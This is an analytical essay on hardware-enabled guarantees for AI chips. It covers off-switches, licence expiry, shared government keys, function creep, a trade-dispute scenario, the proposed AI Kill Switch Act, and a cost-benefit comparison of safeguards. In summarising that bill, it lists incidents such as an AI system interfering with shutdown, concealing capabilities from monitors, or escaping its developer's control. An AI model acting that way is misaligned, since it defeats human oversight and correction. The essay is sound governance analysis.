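The most detailed technical plan, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), is in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency. A second processor, called the guarantee processor, would sit between the AI chip and the outside world, in a sealed case that wipes its secret keys if anyone opens it. The guarantee processor could help a user prove claims about what the chip has done, and could enforce rules by blocking forbidden computations.

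David Dalrymple, one of the plan's authors, originally wanted a more ambitious version, in which chips would enforce internationally agreed rules by themselves and never report to anyone. The first set of rules would also have restricted all later ones, so that no government could add a reporting requirement or an off-switch.

That would have been a nearly complete technical solution to function creep, but Petrie and colleagues now think it is probably infeasible, at least in early versions. Programmers would have to define terms such as "phoning home" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise them in any future update, then put the definitions in code that nobody could correct. The four authors also see little guarantee that the people who set the rules would agree to "tie their own hands".

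### Limits built into the chip

A simpler limit is to leave a function out. If a chip's security circuit can answer a ping but has no connection to anything that stops the chip, an official who wants an off-switch must wait for new hardware. This prevents one kind of authorised extension, from watching customers to cutting them off, on chips already sold. Congress could require a different circuit in later chips, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that chips with new built-in hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development, so buyers would have some warning. However, a fixed circuit would not limit what officials do with the locations it reports.

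A fixed circuit also makes mistakes permanent. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a milder alternative called a ratchet, which would accept updates that loosen the rules and reject any that tighten them. Making updates voluntary would have much the same effect, because owners could decline any that added restrictions.

A baseline ruleset is a compromise that would guarantee some uses of a chip whatever rules came later. The chip would always run in small clusters, or always run particular models that an authority had approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved diagnostic model even if a government let the hospital's licence lapse. This would limit the damage from both hijacking and official misuse. But Petrie and Aarne warn that the right level is hard to choose. If the baseline is too generous, a dangerous developer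 can carry on working, and if it is too strict, it protects almost nobody. Engineers also couldn't fix a flaw in the baseline unless users cooperated.

Reports can also reveal less. A guarantee processor could confirm that a developer trained a model with less than a certain amount of computation, without revealing how much was used. A chip could send anonymous pings to a landmark, time them itself, and report only that it was in a permitted area. This protects against both trade pressure and leaks because officials never receive the other details. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, argue that such checks could make it feasible to export AI chips more widely.

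Whoever chooses the questions could undo much of this protection. An official who may ask only whether training exceeded some threshold can repeat the question with different thresholds, and ten answers are enough to place the amount of training in one of 1,024 (2^10) ranges. The rules therefore have to specify the questions as well as the form of the answers. A chip also cannot work out the answers to some yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user has malicious intentions. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to need physical inspections anyway, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

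An open design helps buyers find hidden functions, including secret back doors. They could read the plans, check the source code and take apart a random sample of chips to confirm that the hardware matches. The sampling has to continue because the maker could later ship chips that differ from the published plans. Manufacturers are unlikely to publish the design of a whole AI chip, but they could make the guarantee processor a separate block and publish only that. Openness also lets outsiders look for flaws that hackers could use. But it doesn't prevent a mandatory lawful update, even if the update is public. An open design may still be weak. CNAS (2024) warned that commercial versions of these mechanisms are not usually built to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand.

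### How many governments must agree

Many plans would divide control among several governments, an option that *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* also mentions. Each government would hold a secret key, and chips would accept only messages with enough valid signatures. No government could then add a new use alone, and a thief would have to steal several keys. But requiring several governments to agree can produce two opposite arrangements, depending on what they must agree to.

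Because an owner can block an order to stop, the only reliable off-switch is a licence that expires, as Petrie and colleagues note. The governments would be signing permission for the chip to keep running. If n governments hold keys and a licence needs k signatures, the number that must refuse before the chip stops is

r = n − k + 1.

If five governments can sign a chip's licence and only one signature is required, all five must refuse to stop the chip. If all five signatures are required, any one government can stop it by doing nothing. Petrie and colleagues list both arrangements and offer the second as a way to ensure international accountability. A buyer worried about trade disputes would be worse off under the second arrangement than with one government in charge, because any of the five could cut the buyer off.

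Requiring more signatures for a new rule, by contrast, makes a restriction harder to add. A design meant to prevent function creep should therefore require many signatures for a new rule and few for a licence. A design meant for emergencies should require few for a new rule and many for a licence, so that one reluctant government cannot veto an urgent rule or keep a dangerous data centre running.

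Nobody has built a prototype of this kind of shared control, and Ansari rates it as speculative. Engineers would have to decide, for instance, what a chip does when a government doesn't respond, and governments would have to decide which of them hold keys.

### A demand to disable chips in a trade dispute

Suppose the United States, the European Union, China, India and Japan hold the keys. The manufacturer loads their public keys when it assembles each chip, as in the basic plan in *International Security Applications*. All five must sign any new set of rules. Each set expires after three months and the chip then locks, unless a majority extends the set. Suppose also that every chip needs a licence, which any one of the five can renew. The United States is in a dispute with Brazil over digital taxes and wants to stop the AI chips in Brazilian data centres.

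1. Washington proposes a rule that would slow down chips in Brazil. The EU refuses to sign, so the chips reject the update. Washington would need all four of the others.
2. Washington refuses to sign the next routine update, hoping that the others will give in before chips everywhere lock. Three of them extend the current rules. Washington would need two partners to make this threat work.
3. Washington stops renewing licences for Brazilian chips, and India renews them. Washington would again need all four of the others.
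4. If chips must also prove their location in order to run, Washington switches off the American landmarks near Brazil. Anonymous pings are no defence, because Washington is targeting a whole country. Landmarks run by other governments are, if the chips accept them.
5. Washington orders Nvidia to help.

The design defeats the first four attempts, but the order to Nvidia could succeed, because the five governments control only the guarantee processor. If the AI chip's own firmware still needs only Nvidia's signature, Nvidia could issue an update that slows chips in Brazil. The data centres could decline to install it, but they would also miss any security fixes it included. Washington could also have ordered a hidden override years earlier, or could order Nvidia to load different keys into future chips. Nvidia could not easily block the licences, since owners can receive them through any channel.

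The quickest version of the control, a licence requirement added through a firmware update, is the most exposed to function creep. Chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so a requirement for five governments' consent would depend on Nvidia's promise to honour it, and an American order could override that promise. A government rushing to prepare for a crisis would probably start with this version.

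Washington could also pressure the other key holders, as it did Swift in 2018. The five governments might weaken the design themselves. Petrie and Aarne note that an update can change who must approve later updates. In an emergency, the five might let the United States and Japan sign new rules without the others, to save time. Once the emergency ended, the chips would require all five signatures again only if both of those governments agreed.

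Replacing the veto with a vote wouldn't solve this. If four of the five countries could pass a rule, they could slow down a type of chip or model used mainly by the fifth. *International Security Applications* predicts that major states will demand a veto for this reason.

### Why the controls are flexible

Nobody knows what an AI emergency would look like. Rules written today might limit the computation used to train a model, but the danger might come from running thousands of copies of an existing model. A fixed limit on training wouldn't help then, whereas engineers could reprogram a flexible control to respond. O'Gara and colleagues value flexible mechanisms for this reason.

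An update process meant for emergencies could also deliver a rule designed to win a tariff dispute, and a chip could not distinguish the two because both would arrive as code with valid signatures. *International Security Applications* considers a rule against favouring or harming particular states, but acknowledges that it would be hard to express in precise technical terms. Until that can be done, every restriction on future updates will block some legitimate emergency uses as well as abuses.

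Petrie and colleagues think the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's original idea is probably a chip that only verifies claims, with no forced updates, even though this gives up some of the controls' power. Governments could still punish a country that failed to prove it was keeping an agreement, but only with the means they already have.

*International Security Applications* adds a security argument for using chips only to verify compliance. If chips enforced the rules and one country secretly found a way around them, its rivals' chips would stay locked while it continued developing AI. With verification alone, the rivals could drop the agreement as soon as they detected the violation. This argument seems right for competition between major powers, but it is less convincing for a terrorist group with stolen chips, which would have nothing to lose by refusing to prove compliance.

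### What the law could add

*The Open-Weight Paradox* supports governance through hardware but leaves accountability and legitimacy to institutions. A closed list of purposes would specify when officials may use a control. A ban on all other uses, like those in the German and Singaporean statutes, would stop officials from relying on a different law instead. Both safeguards prevent authorised extension by the officials they cover, but the legislature could repeal them or an agency could ignore them in secret. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* suggests that constitutional limits might be appropriate, and these would be harder to repeal.

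Safeguards need to be written as explicit prohibitions. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* says the draft American chip bill prohibits features that disable a chip without due process, but the August 2025 and June 2026 versions contain no such prohibition and only avoid requiring kill switches.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, is a useful example of these limits in legislation, though it covers AI systems and not chips. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it in July 2026. Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from very large AI systems would have to keep a way of shutting them down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to act only after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

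- somebody or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage;
- the system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escaped its developer's or operator's control.

The response must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report it to Congress.

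A trade dispute is not on this list, and only Congress could add it. Every year the Secretary would revise the definitions of the companies and systems covered, but not the kinds of incident. The fourth kind is very broad, however. It includes a system that pursues any goal its developer or operator did not intend, which might describe an ordinary malfunction, and the Secretary decides whether such an incident has happened. Companies would also have to be able to suspend any user whom the Secretary identified as likely to break the law or the terms of service. The emergency power doesn't extend to such users unless an incident has occurred, but the means of cutting them off would already exist if a later Congress wanted to broaden its use.

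Court review would come late. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. No answer would count as a refusal. The company could take the order to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days, but the bill doesn't suspend the order while the company waits for the Secretary's answer. If a company's data centre lost $1 million a day and the judges took 90 days, the company would lose $90 million even if it won the case.

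A chip law could let officials order chips shut off immediately, but make the order lapse after a week unless a judge confirmed it. This would limit the harm from misuse without slowing the response to an emergency. But if the chips are shut off by letting their licences expire, they stay off until somebody signs new ones, even after the order has lapsed. So the court, or a government outside the dispute, would need a key that could renew the licences.

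The Kill Switch Act has no expiry date. An expiry date would end officials' power unless Congress voted to keep it, though Congress can renew a power with little debate, especially inside a large defence bill. The flexHEG plan includes a technical equivalent called a binding commitment, in which the owner accepts a set of rules for a fixed period and can't cancel them. Unless the owner renews the rules, they lapse at the end of the period and the chip keeps working. A dangerous developer would not renew, so the rules would bind it only for the first period.

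The bill offers no compensation for a wrongful shutdown either. A right to compensation would repay the owner and make officials more careful, provided the law defined "wrongful" as any shutdown for an unlisted purpose. A Malaysian company might trust the promise only if an arbitrator outside the United States held the money. Even then, a rich government might decide that winning a trade dispute was worth the payment. Compensation would do little about secret misuse of location data, because the owner would not know to claim it.

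### When building early would be worth it

The insurance argument for chip controls comes down to a comparison. Building early is worthwhile if

p × B > K + q × M.

Here p is the chance of a crisis in which the control works, and B is the harm it would then prevent. K is the cost of building it, q is the chance that somebody misuses it, and M is the harm from misuse. p should include only crises that arrive too quickly for governments to build the control after a warning.

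The chance of misuse grows the longer the control exists. If it is 5% each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in ten years is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a control costs $2 billion to build and has a 10% chance over ten years of meeting a suitable crisis, in which it would prevent $100 billion of harm. Suppose also that it has a 40% chance of being misused, which would do $30 billion of harm. The expected benefit is $10 billion, while the building cost plus the expected harm from misuse is 2 + 0.40 × 30 = $14 billion, so not building is better. Safeguards change this result, as the table shows in billions of dollars.

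| Design | Assumed effect | Benefit | Cost | Misuse | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch without safeguards | None | 10 | 2 | 12 | −4 |
| Several governments must agree to a shutdown | Misuse falls to 1% a year; a veto blocks half of the proper uses | 5 | 2 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Closed list and ban on other uses | Misuse falls to 2% a year; one crisis in five is not on the list | 8 | 2 | 5.5 | +0.5 |
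| Fast court review | Harm from misuse falls to $10 billion; judges wrongly block one proper use in ten | 9 | 2 | 4 | +3 |
| Expiry after three years, with no renewal | Fewer years of both crisis and misuse | 3.1 | 2 | 4.3 | −3.2 |
| Yes-or-no reports, no off-switch | Prevents $30 billion in a crisis; misuse does $1 billion of harm; cheaper to build | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | +2.1 |

Other guesses would change the order of the rows, so the table doesn't show that courts are better than vetoes. It does show that a safeguard that removes most of the misuse can still be barely worth having if it also blocks half of the proper uses. An open design would lower q and raise K somewhat. A fixed circuit would lower M, and would also lower B if responding to the crisis required a function that the designers had left out. Compensation would mainly lower q, by making misuse more expensive for the government.

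Expiry does badly in the table because a control that expires costs as much to build as a permanent one but covers fewer years. The table leaves out the main benefit of expiry, which is that Congress can drop the control if the danger fades and keep it if the danger grows.

Most of the disagreement is probably about B. If the control would prevent $1 trillion of harm, the expected benefit is $100 billion, and even the unprotected off-switch is easily worth building. People who fear that AI could kill everyone would choose a far larger figure. But M also rises as AI becomes more important. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI chips, the power to switch them off becomes more dangerous in the wrong hands, and more tempting to use as a threat.

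### The case that no safeguard is enough

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, rejects chip controls for regulating AI within the United States. The paper argues that on-chip monitoring of users' computing would be at least a "government-mandated security vulnerability", and at worst a back door for watching all AI work on those chips. Ball calls this trade-off "unshakeable" and cites the Salt Typhoon hacks as a warning. On this view, safeguards can make abuse less likely, but the monitoring system would still be a target for hackers and future governments.

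This objection is strong against detailed usage reports and off-switches but weak against a ping or a fixed yes-or-no report. Ball also acknowledges that a check in the chip could help the developers of open models, who can't monitor how people use their models, by relieving them of any duty to try.

Ball also objects that controls push rivals to build their own chips, a point Vipra makes too, and that they could push users towards an underground market. These objections are harder for safeguards to address. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) notes that CNAS's licensing plan would need countries to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip carries the mechanism, and a country with its own chip industry could decline. Shared keys and court review might reassure an ally, but review by American courts is unlikely to make China trust an American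 chip.

Controls can also expand as governments close loopholes. Ball points out that the controls began as a "small yard, high fence" around a few products for China, and that efforts to stop evasion turned them into the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule within about two years. Preventing this kind of expansion would take a separate limit on which countries and products the controls can cover. A closed list of purposes would not have prevented the expansion Ball describes, because the purpose hardly changed.

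Ball would instead let government-authorised private bodies certify AI developers that volunteer. Certified companies would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI. This scheme avoids building any new power into hardware, but it would do nothing about smuggled chips or a foreign government's secret project.

### Inspections without chip controls

Inspectors could do part of that work by visiting data centres, counting the chips against a register, and checking seals and electricity records. Infrared images from above might reveal undeclared sites by their heat. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use now, though it takes a lot of labour and can't be continuous. Petrie and colleagues concede that inspections and similar methods might make flexHEGs unnecessary if the most important countries trusted one another enough.

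*FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* argues that inspections, reporting duties and limits on who may buy chips would intrude more on privacy and freedom than a chip that checks compliance locally. A company with trade secrets might well prefer the chip. But inspectors have a large advantage in limiting function creep, because a government can expel them. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of the countries concerned and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. Inspectors can still spy, as some did in Iraq, but they can't turn off a country's computers during a tariff dispute.

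They also can't stop a dangerous training run abroad within hours. They would have to report it and rely on the host government to cut the power. Inspections might be enough if an AI crisis took months to unfold, because there would be time to negotiate. But if it took days and the host government was running the project itself, only a control already in the chips could stop the training run remotely, and that government would have had a strong reason to buy chips without one.
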